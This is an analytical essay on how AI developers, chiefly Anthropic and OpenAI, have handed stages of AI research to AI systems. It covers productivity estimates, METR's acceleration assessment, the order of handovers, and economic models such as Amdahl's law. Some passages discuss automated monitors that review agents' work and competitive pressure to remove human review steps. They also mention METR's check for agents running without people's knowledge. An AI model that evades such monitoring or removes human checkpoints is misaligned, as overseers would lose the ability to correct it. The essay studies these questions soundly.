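Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, and the share has since passed 90%. But this share doesn't measure how much output has grown. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If Claude now writes 90 of those 100, its share is 90% and output hasn't changed. If the engineer still writes 100 and Claude adds 900, its share is also 90%, but output has risen tenfold.

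Agent hours measure effort, which agents can waste. Agents may also be idle for some of those hours. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic as saying that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August, and that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. If the 30,000 included waiting sessions in that proportion, only about 6,000 agents would have been working at any one time.

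The pace of progress, meaning how fast the company's models improve, depends on computing power and on which ideas people try, as well as on labour. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to estimate it from Anthropic's code output. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps only with code, a standard economic model gives

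researcher's output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83 times the old level

The exponent is the half of the time spent on coding. Kwa then uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45:

| Quantity | Increase | How Kwa gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per person | 8 times | Anthropic's count |
| One researcher's output | 2.83 times | 8^0.5 |
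| Pace of research, with computing power unchanged | 1.77 times | 2.83^0.55 |

The middle figure depends little on how easily code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding much faster for the amount of code to rise eightfold. In one plausible case, researchers code for only 17% of their time but 23 times as fast, and their output rises 2.75 times. If code is a good substitute, they might code for 83% of their time at about five times the old speed, and their output rises 2.91 times.

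The quality of the code matters more. In a randomized trial METR ran in early 2025, developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines (the central estimate) when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, the real increase is about 4.4 times. In a version of the model where AI speeds up routine code more than important code, researchers then produce 1.84 to 2.08 times as much as before. Kwa's overall guess is about 2.5 times, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

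Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's software a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned anyone to the job for that long, so the fixes didn't save it four years of research time. In 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected engineers to become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. Kwa's estimate is higher, though the padded-code version comes close to Redwood's.

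### The fourfold productivity claim

Staff surveys can estimate AI's effect on productivity without counting lines of code. In an earlier survey by Anthropic, employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude much of the low-value extra work. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower but found the overall claim plausible.

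There are good reasons to doubt such answers. In METR's trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though they had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff have. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also objected to the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey on model use, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

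Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes what Anthropic inferred from its figures. If the fourfold gain were real, the author would "radically shorten" their timelines for advanced AI. Anthropic had estimated that productivity would have to rise around fortyfold, roughly ten times the gain it observed, to double its overall progress. Redwood thought a fortyfold gain would do far more than that, at least if it meant that each researcher worked forty times faster. It guessed that a fivefold gain would be enough to double progress.

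The disagreement is over how much faster research goes when people work faster but have no more computing power. If the pace of research is proportional to labour raised to some power *a*, each estimate implies a value of *a* and a different result for a fourfold gain:

| Estimate | Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Implied *a* | Effect of a fourfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 40 times | 0.19 | 1.3 times |
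| AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood understands it | About 8 times | 0.33 | 1.6 times |
| Redwood's guess | About 5 times | 0.43 | 1.8 times |
| Greenblatt's formula, as Kwa uses it | 3.5 times | 0.55 | 2.1 times |

If Anthropic's estimate is right, the company could report a fourfold gain in output while its progress was still far from twice as fast. Under any of the other estimates, the same report would mean that either progress had sped up considerably or employees were overestimating their output. Redwood's post calls for better internal measurements and describes them as difficult but feasible.

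The choice of estimate affects how much automation it would take to reach a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In April, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview described the acceleration due to AI as "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's overall progress. Kwa points out that if labour matters as little as even Greenblatt's formula suggests, a threshold set at a doubling might not trigger until AI had automated more than 90% of coding. Kwa estimates that computing power would meanwhile grow threefold a year, which would multiply the pace of research by another 3^0.45, or about 1.6, without counting towards the threshold.

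### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR instead measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

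METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. After October 2025, the score grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. To explain the difference, METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

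Outsiders would have had trouble seeing this acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the data from public models alone could be explained by one jump at Mythos and an otherwise constant rate of progress. Mowshowitz thinks the data from unreleased models rule out that explanation. Those data also raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9.

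METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in progress, but was very unsure of that figure and thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier pace. That is very close to Kwa's 1.77, but the agreement doesn't mean much because METR's range for the total runs from 1.3 to 3.

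Most of the best evidence is not public. METR let Anthropic redact confidential information, provided METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Mowshowitz infers that the full evidence for acceleration is stronger than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

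The result was higher than some specialists had expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The result also affected how METR saw Anthropic's safety commitments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After reading the assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

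### Google DeepMind and Chinese developers

Much less is known about other companies. Google DeepMind has described particular handovers, such as AlphaEvolve's work on the software that trains Gemini, but it does not appear to have published an index of its staff's work or a count of agent hours. In 2025 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expected AI to be able to do a researcher's job within a few years. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an investigation with access to internal models and usage information at Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. The investigation assessed the risk of agents running without people's knowledge, so its conclusions don't include an estimate of how much AI has sped up Google's research.

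Chinese developers are often more open about how they train a model than about how their employees work. DeepSeek has explained how its model grades its own answers during reinforcement learning, and Moonshot has described what it filtered out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Such reports help to date when a stage was handed over, but they don't show how many agents the companies' engineers use. Chinese companies do have capable agents to use. TrainExplorer, which beat GPT-5.6 Sol at post-training small models, runs on GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

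## Whether the stages were handed over in a consistent order

Developers have disclosed enough to give rough dates for most handovers. "First use" in the table means the first documented use in a major model.

| Stage | First demonstration | First use | End of item-by-item checks | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter search | Before 2012 | Unknown | From the start | Choose the range, the score and the budget |
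| Architecture search | Before 2012 | 2024 (Nvidia's cut-down Llama) | From the start | Design the main architecture, choose what to test at scale |
| Data filtering | By 2019 | 2020 (GPT-3) | From the start | Write criteria, set cut-offs, read samples |
| Synthetic data | 2022 | 2024 (Nemotron-4) | From the start | Choose the sources and the mix, read samples |
| AI feedback | 2022 | 2023 (Claude) | From the start | Write principles and some rubrics, check the judges |
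| Red-teaming | 2022 | 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | From the start | Think of new kinds of harm, probe by hand |
| Evaluation writing | 2022 | 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | From the start | Choose the behaviours, read selected transcripts |
| Research code | 2021 | 2025 (Claude) | Unknown | Set goals, review a good deal of the code |
| Review | 2024 | 2026 (OpenAI, Anthropic) | By 2026 | Read the few cases that monitors pass on |
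| Research direction | 2024 | None documented | Not reached | Set priorities, judge ideas and results |

Several of these dates depend on what counts as a handover. The 2021 date for research code refers to GitHub's Copilot, which Owen cites as an early coding assistant in large-scale use, though it wasn't made for research. Staff at Anthropic were copying short snippets from chatbots by 2023, but Claude wrote only a few percent of the company's merged code until the release of Claude Code in February 2025. The 2023 date for AI feedback is when Anthropic published the principles it used to train Claude. The dates for red-teaming and evaluation writing both refer to Petri, which does some of each.

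Review here means checking research work such as code and experiments. Scoring answers during reinforcement learning counts as AI feedback. The 2024 date for both review and research direction comes from *The AI Scientist*, whose system proposed its own topics and used a model to review its papers.

Developers seldom say how they chose hyperparameters such as the learning rate. The closest documented case of handing this choice to an AI model is AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini in 2025, but AlphaEvolve tuned the tile sizes of a kernel, not a setting of the model.

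The dates on which checking ended barely rank the stages, because in seven of the ten nobody ever checked each item after the automated system took over. By contrast, people still read much of the research code that models write. They have never read most of the training data that models write, even though models could write code before anyone had shown that they could write useful training data.

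### Counting pairs of stages

The stages did not follow a single order, because the order of first demonstration sometimes differs from the order of first use. Research code was first demonstrated in 2021, a year before AI feedback, but was first used in 2025, two years after AI feedback. Data filtering came before research code on both measures, as it was first demonstrated in 2019 and first used in 2020.

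The comparison leaves out hyperparameter search because its first use is unknown. The other nine stages make 36 pairs (9 × 8 / 2). A pair counts as tied if both stages have the same year in either column. Research direction counts as the last stage to enter use because no company has reported handing it over.

| Version of the count | Agree | Disagree | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine stages, dated as above | 22 | 4 | 10 |
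| Research code dated from chatbot snippets (2023) | 24 | 3 | 9 |
| Architecture search treated as not yet in use | 17 | 9 | 10 |
| All ten stages, with hyperparameter search dated from the Gemini kernel (2025) | 24 | 7 | 14 |
| Without review and research direction | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| The same seven, with filtering dated from language models | 4 | 6 | 11 |

The 22 to 4 score is weaker evidence for one order than it appears, because 14 of the 22 agreements involve review and research direction, which are late by both dates. Among the other seven stages, the score is only 8 to 4.

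Five of those eight agreements involve data filtering, which comes early because a simple classifier counts as an automated system. If only language models counted, the date of first use would be 2024, when Meta used Llama 2 to judge pages for Llama 3. As far as the record here goes, no one had shown that such filtering worked before the burst of papers in 2022, so filtering would come after AI feedback and red-teaming in the order of first demonstration. With that one change, more pairs would disagree than agree.

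With so few stages, a single corrected date can affect up to eight pairs. Companies also choose what to disclose, so a stage can look late simply because nobody wrote about it. Pistillo and colleagues describe companies' reporting on these handovers as voluntary and sporadic, with each company using its own metrics. Chan and colleagues add that most existing data comes from tests of what models can do, which may not reflect how much work companies have automated.

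In all six versions, people handed over some of the data and scoring work before much of the code, and they have kept research direction longest. The order of the stages in between depends heavily on the definitions.

### The awkward cases

Architecture search fits a consistent order worst. Researchers had working methods before 2012, but architecture search took well over a decade to go from first demonstration to a major model, while AI feedback took about a year. Even the 2024 date depends on a loose definition, because Nvidia's search altered a finished transformer that people had designed. For readers who would exclude this case, the 17 to 9 count is the better one.

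The four demonstrations from 2022 pose a different problem, because all six pairs among synthetic data, AI feedback, red-teaming and evaluation writing are tied by year. Months can separate some of them. The red-teaming paper came out in February, STaR in March, and the papers on Constitutional AI and model-written evaluations in December. That settles four of the six pairs, and three of the four disagree with the order of first use. Red-teaming, for example, was the earliest of the four to appear and among the last that a developer documented in a major model. But a gap of a few weeks between two papers may only show which team finished writing first, so the four are better treated as one event.

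The job of scoring answers in mathematics and code went from people to a neural network and then to much simpler programs, whereas in the usual account people give way to simple algorithms, then to language models and finally to agents. In 2022, a reward model learned from people's ratings and supplied the reward during training. By the time of *DeepSeek-R1*, in early 2025, DeepSeek had replaced the learned model with ordinary programs for reasoning tasks. A program that compares two numbers gets a 0 on Epoch AI's scale, so a history that tracked only the automation level would miss this handover.

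### Different developers, different halves of the record

No developer has documented all ten stages. Meta, NVIDIA and DeepSeek have explained a good deal about their data and rewards but much less about how their engineers use agents, while Anthropic and OpenAI have recently done the reverse. The table therefore combines OpenAI's date for filtering with NVIDIA's for synthetic data and Anthropic's for AI feedback, so its order may never have occurred at any one company.

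Anthropic and OpenAI can be compared on a few stages. Both had described training with AI feedback by the end of 2024, before agents wrote most of their research code, and both had automated monitors reviewing agents' work by 2026. Neither has handed over research direction. In September 2026 OpenAI said its staff still set the research agenda, chose which ideas and findings to follow up, and made the final decisions on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. Anthropic says people are still better at judging which problems matter and which results to trust.

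The agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic is weaker evidence than it would be if the companies were independent, because they compete for the same staff, read each other's papers and have had similar models at similar times. Their current levels of automation are also difficult to compare stage by stage because, as Pistillo and colleagues note, OpenAI does not report its levels and Anthropic reports them only as shares of its work as a whole.

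### The order within a stage

The pattern is more regular within stages than between them. In each of the eight table rows above review and research direction, people have handed over a large part of the execution and kept the most important decisions. For example, people still choose the cut-off a classifier uses to sort pages and the behaviour Petri tests for. Pistillo and colleagues reach the same view of AI companies in general. They say the handover of execution is nearly complete, the handover of review is moving quickly, and the handover of decision-making is the least advanced.

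AI models usually take over reviewing work after they take over doing it, though the gap varies. The gap is visible in research code. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and an automated Claude reviewer was reading proposed changes before they could be merged. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past incidents, it would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. There was no gap for web pages, because there were always too many for people to check.

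Agents now produce so much work that other kinds of review are moving the same way. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff have built tools to monitor the agents instead. Pistillo and colleagues report that automated monitors at OpenAI pass on at most one coding session in 10,000 for further review.

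This order holds only within a stage. Across the pipeline, review sometimes came first. Language models were judging other models' answers in 2022, years before agents wrote most of the research code.

Decisions may come last partly by definition, because people may call a choice a decision while they make it themselves and execution once a machine makes it. For example, choosing the next learning rate to try counted as a researcher's judgement until Bayesian optimization could do it, and then it counted as a step in running a search.

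Anthropic describes the change without those labels, by comparing it to seniority at work. A new employee gets a specified task, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next. Anthropic says Claude has moved from specified tasks to goals, so people still supply the goal but no longer have to supply the method. This claim about who chooses what could turn out to be false, because a company could let agents choose a team's next project while people still approved each code change.

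Agents have already chosen goals in small projects. *The AI Scientist* picked its own topics in 2024, when its code was still unreliable, so decisions can be handed over before execution is reliable. In Anthropic's April 2026 project on weak supervision, agents designed every experiment, and people chose only the problem and the scoring. The pattern of handing over decisions last fits frontier development better than research on small models.

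Handovers may also proceed by line of research. Pistillo and colleagues warn that an average can hide a closed loop, in which AI leads every task in one area while people remain involved in most of the company's other work. For example, AI could plausibly lead every task in kernel optimization while people still largely handled data policy. An order of stages or functions would not describe such a company well.

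### What eight researchers expected in 2024

Owen's interviews for Epoch AI provide a forecast to compare with the record. Owen spoke with eight researchers for an hour each. Four of them had helped develop large language models at frontier companies or leading open models. The researchers described their work and said what they expected AI to take over in the following five years. Owen sorted the tasks by how easy they seemed to automate.

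| Rating in 2024 | Tasks | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | First versions of code, debugging, monitoring training runs | Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's merged code; OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of training-run checks |
| Unclear | Detailed experiment plans, improving performance, organising large training runs | Agents plan experiments in small projects and can make a small training program 52 times faster, but fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks |
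| Harder | High-level planning, analysing results | People still set priorities and decide which results to trust |

The ranking has held up well, including its middle row. Inference coding mostly involves making a large system run efficiently, a task the researchers had not confidently classed as easy or hard. Udinmwen's report of the failures shows that "engineering" covers tasks of very different difficulty, as Owen's categories already suggested, so it doesn't contradict the prediction that engineering would come first.

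The researchers were less accurate about what had already happened. According to Owen's summary, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), all eight expected engineering to drive automation, and only two named data generation or curation as promising. Yet Meta had just described using Llama 2 to filter data for Llama 3, and NVIDIA had reported that nearly all its fine-tuning data was synthetic. Owen's background section also mentions synthetic data and AI feedback as ways AI was already contributing. The researchers were describing their own daily work, and few of them would have spent much of it grading web pages. "Engineering before ideas" was a good forecast for the work researchers still did themselves, but it didn't describe the whole pipeline, where much of the data and scoring work had been handed to models before the engineering.

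Most also expected slower progress. Six of the eight thought AI would mainly assist them and would not fully automate any significant task within five years. One called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit, whereas Kwa estimates that the output of Anthropic's researchers has increased by about 150%. The two most optimistic researchers predicted that agents would carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions by 2029. Agents were doing so in Anthropic's weak-supervision project 20 months after Owen published the interviews. The cautious majority may still be right about full automation, since Anthropic rated none of the work in its index as fully autonomous in August 2026 and the five years are less than half over.

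Four researchers pointed out that someone has to inspect an unreliable agent's work, which could use up the time the agent saves. This problem has since become prominent. They were right about how much time inspection takes, but companies have dealt with much of the problem by having other models check the work first.

Ideas are still coming late, as expected, but the gap may be closing. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher was about to go off course, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the suggestions. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so neither figure means that Claude has better judgement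 than its researchers, and the improvement between models is more informative.

### The sequence in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts the order in which AI will gain certain abilities. A forum summary, *AI 2027 what superintelligence looks like*, lists the milestones as a superhuman coder, then an AI researcher, then superintelligence, all within months of each other in 2027. Epoch AI explains that the predicted date for the superhuman coder came partly from extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete.

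So far, the scenario has been right about the broad direction. Agents took over much of the coding at AI companies while people kept control of research priorities. But its sequence begins with code, so it provides little information about the order in which data filtering, synthetic data and AI feedback were handed over before that. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a detailed commentary on the scenario, calls for more detail on the specific activities that make up AI research and the abilities needed to speed them up.

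A model reaching a milestone is also different from a company handing over the work. A company could have a model that chooses research projects well and not let it choose them, or could let a model choose them even though it chose badly. The record of what companies have delegated is therefore only an indirect test of the scenario.

The steps also overlap more than the milestones suggest, because some research ability has arrived before coding ability is complete. In November 2026 OpenAI's agents still failed most complex inference coding tasks, so they were not yet superhuman coders on at least one important kind of code. Seven months earlier, agents had carried out an open-ended research project at Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though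 Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". No one can judge before 2027 whether the full milestones will still come in the predicted order and within months of each other.

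## What determines the order

The number of items to judge probably affected the order in which people handed over the stages more than any other single cause, but several causes usually act together. The table lists six kinds of work in the order that automated systems took them over, with ratings based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Work | Items to judge | Checking one item | Cost of one mistake |
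|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Billions of pages | No agreed answer, but junk is easy to spot | Tiny |
| AI feedback | Millions of answers | Easy in mathematics, disputed for tone and harm | Tiny |
| Architecture search | Thousands of designs | Easy for small models, very expensive at full size | Low until the final choice |
| Research code | Thousands of changes | Tests catch some faults | Usually modest and reversible |
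| Research direction | Dozens of choices | Takes months and may never be settled | Months of work and computing |
| Release | A few models a year | Some faults show only after release | Potentially enormous |

Model capability, the computing power each trial needs and accountability for the result also matter.

### Ease of checking

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. A finished sudoku takes seconds to check, however long it took to solve. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and finding out whether a new diet works would take years. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for training:

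- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks real quality.
- The check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

A model then gets many updates during training, each based on a clear signal.

As evidence, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But Wei also says a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so few cases could count against the law. *benchmarking real work* similarly argues that benchmarks include too few tasks that are hard to evaluate, so they may overestimate how well AI does long pieces of work.

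Verifier's law fits the scoring of mathematics and the tuning of kernels, where a program can check the answer or time the code. It fits data filtering badly, because filtering was among the first stages handed over to models even though there is no correct answer to whether a web page is good. Models began writing much of programmers' code only later, although programmers had already had automatic tests for decades.

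Developers can check a data filter even when the pages themselves are hard to judge, by training a small model on the filtered data and seeing whether the model improves. How easy a stage is to check also depends partly on how much work people have already put into making it checkable. As Wei notes, a competition problem becomes trivial to check once someone has the answer key, and a set of test cases does the same for code. Rubrics also make checking easier, but they are less exact.

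*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) uses a related distinction, from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task lacks them, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. The paper adds that some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how they know. A task is hard to supervise when people's judgement of the output is systematically wrong.

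Data filtering and choosing a research direction are both fuzzy, but the first is mostly easy to supervise and the second is hard. Many stages combine crisp and fuzzy work. Even automated red-teaming, which looks crisp, requires judgements about which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read an ambiguous transcript, and a company that hands over the whole job hands over those judgements too.

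Leike (2026) reports in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers at Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress. Leike doesn't think this rules out automating alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers have already found ways to score work in several areas of alignment, including the supervision of strong models by weak ones. In other areas, they could write a rubric, let models optimize for it, and revise it when the models exploit it.

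### Volume and reversibility

Automation is attractive for stages with many items because it saves labour. Having many items also makes an automated system's errors easier to measure. The FineWeb team, for example, could measure its classifier's error rate on a large set of held-out pages. Nobody can do that for release decisions, because each company makes few of them and the circumstances keep changing.

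However, the volume of work isn't fixed in advance. Agents that write code have given people more to review, and agents that propose experiments likewise give them more proposals to choose from.

How much harm a mistake does depends on whether people can notice it and recover. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, most of whom believed, despite a lack of evidence, that a substance called the aether carried light waves. Later experiments and theory corrected them. The mistake wasted effort, but physicists could keep testing the idea safely. If an overconfident safety assessment leads a company to deploy a dangerous system, the company may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

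*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the same institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A developer training an AI to make money could take feedback from a simulated trading account, then a real one, and eventually the value of a whole company. Each step measures the real goal more directly but risks more. Capabilities research has similar intermediate steps, because a bad idea eventually leads to a poor benchmark score. For alignment, the most direct test would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence and observe the results.

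The note concludes that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research. The evidence partly supports this. Agents have done alignment research at Anthropic, but on problems with a safe score that was measured on small models.

### A simple rule

A rule of thumb combines several of these causes. As an illustration, suppose a company hands over a piece of work when

labour saved per item > extra error rate × cost of an uncaught error

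The extra error rate is how much more often the automated system makes a mistake that nobody catches, compared with a person. Easier checking lowers it, because more mistakes get caught. With invented but plausible figures, the rule gives opposite answers for a web page and a release:

| | Filtering one web page | One release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour | 2.25 minutes at $20 an hour | Ten people for 40 hours at $200 an hour |
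| Labour saved | $0.75 | $80,000 |
| Extra error rate | 10 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Cost of an uncaught error | $0.03 | $1 billion |
| Expected cost of handing over | $0.003 | $10 million |
| Result | Hand over | Keep |

A bad page costs 3 cents, its share of a $50 million training run on 1.7 billion pages, assuming it does no other harm. The saving is 250 times the expected cost for a page, whereas for the release the expected cost is 125 times the saving.

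Handing over the release decision would be worthwhile only if the extra error rate were below 1 in 12,500. To be 95% confident that a system's error rate was that low, a company would need to observe about 37,500 comparable decisions without a mistake. At ten releases a year, that would take 3,750 years, so the company would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests on simulated decisions.

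The rule does not account for errors that a flawed filter repeats across a whole corpus, or for the danger from planted pages. It also compares the system with a person, but the realistic alternative to a language-model filter is a cruder filter or none, because nobody would pay $1.3 billion to have people read those 1.7 billion pages.

Whoever applies the rule also decides which costs to count. Pistillo and colleagues point out that AI companies take the risks but the public may bear the consequences. If half the $1 billion fell on outsiders and the company ignored that half, it would calculate an expected cost of $5 million and might hand over a decision that society would want people to keep.

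The rule also leaves out the value of time. If the committee takes a week to decide, and each week's delay costs the company $20 million in sales, handing over the decision saves $20.08 million against an expected cost of $10 million. Handing it over then becomes worthwhile, even though the system is no more reliable than before.

### Amdahl's law and the pressure on human steps

Delay matters more as the rest of the work gets faster. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it becomes faster:

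S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original working time that people hand over, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Take a project that used to need 100 days. If agents do 90 days' worth of the work ten times as fast, their part takes 9 days and people's part still takes 10. The project takes 19 days, so S is about 5.3. If agents do 99 days' worth at the same speed, the project takes 10.9 days and S is about 9.2.

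People's 10 days were a tenth of the original project but are more than half of the 19-day one, though nobody has slowed down. This makes each remaining human step a more tempting target. The table shows how much faster the whole project would become if agents took over one more day's worth of the original work:

| Share automated | Speed-up if agents are 10 times as fast | Gain from one more day | Speed-up if agents are 100 times as fast | Gain from one more day |
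|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.7% | 2.0 | 2% |
| 90% | 5.3 | 5% | 9.2 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.2 | 9% | 50.3 | 99% |

Handing over the last day's work nearly doubles the speed of the whole project when agents are very fast. The table assumes that agents speed up every task equally, but people tend to keep the tasks that AI does worst, so handing those over would speed up the project less than the table shows.

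Pistillo and colleagues use Amdahl's law to argue that a company loses more and more by holding back on automation, especially if it believes that an early lead over its competitors could become permanent. Toner and colleagues expect competition to drive developers to automate as fast as they can, even if they dislike the effects. The handover of code review after people had become the bottleneck is consistent with this. But no company has yet announced that it has handed over release decisions, where mistakes are far more serious.

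The law also explains why automating one large task can raise overall output less than expected. Leike mentions an informal poll from around November 2025, in which managers of alignment teams at Anthropic said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Their answers imply that the tools multiplied their teams' output by roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Claude was by then writing almost all the research code, but the rest of the work had sped up less.

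### Where the law misleads

Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays the same and that each part waits for the one before it. Neither is always true in research. An engineer who runs five agent sessions can attend to one while the other four wait, so even if each agent waits 80% of the time, removing the waiting wouldn't necessarily make the project five times as fast.

People can also reorganize the work so that it depends less on skills that models lack. Leike suggests that if models have poor research taste, developers could let them try many ideas, including ones that a good researcher would reject, then filter the findings and have models replicate the most interesting ones. This replaces some human judgement with computing power. According to Leike, choices based on taste already take up very little of researchers' time. If the share were 2%, automating everything else could make research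 up to 50 times faster, with people still making all of those choices.

The distinction between work in sequence and work in parallel changes the numbers a great deal. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* assumes that software research supplies two-fifths of AI progress and that other sources, such as more computing power, supply the rest at an unchanged rate. If AI makes software progress three times as fast, the total becomes

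2/5 × 3 + 3/5 = 1.8 times as fast

If the two parts had to happen one after the other, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of only 1.4 times. The post lowers its estimate to about 1.6 times because software research also needs computing power for experiments. Its guess for a tenfold speed-up in labour is 3.2 times, whereas Amdahl's law with the same shares could never give more than 1.7.

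New kinds of work can offset the handover of existing work. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that further progress needs contributions AI can't yet make. People's share of the work then stops shrinking, and they remain central even if progress is fast. Some of this has already happened. Ten years ago, hardly anyone wrote rubrics for AI judges or read transcripts that an automated auditor had selected.

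### How economists model automation by task

Economists have studied a similar problem for whole economies. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start from a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira. Output depends on many tasks, and workers do each one until someone automates it, after which machines can do it instead. In the simplest version, output is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

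where K is capital (machines), L is labour, A is general productivity and α is the importance of the tasks already automated. If A grows at a rate g, output per person eventually grows at g / (1 − α). With g at 1% a year, raising α from a third to a half lifts growth from 1.5% to 2%.

Growth in the United States stayed fairly stable for most of the twentieth century, although by this reasoning it should have risen steadily as automation spread. One explanation, from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is that people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones. The expanding-pie account applies much the same idea to AI research.

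Aghion and colleagues offer another explanation, that tasks are weak links. A surplus of one task's output can't make up for a shortage of another's, just as a car factory with unlimited engines still needs wheels. As machines make some things cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on whatever is still slow to produce. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, which means growth depends on the essential things that are hardest to improve.

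Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write total output as

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the output of task i and σ measures how easily one task's output can replace another's. For weak links, σ is below 1. If σ is one half and there are two tasks with an output of 1 each, total output is 0.5. Making one task's output infinite only raises the total to 1. With σ at one half, the formula has the same structure as Amdahl's law, because the time each task takes simply adds up.

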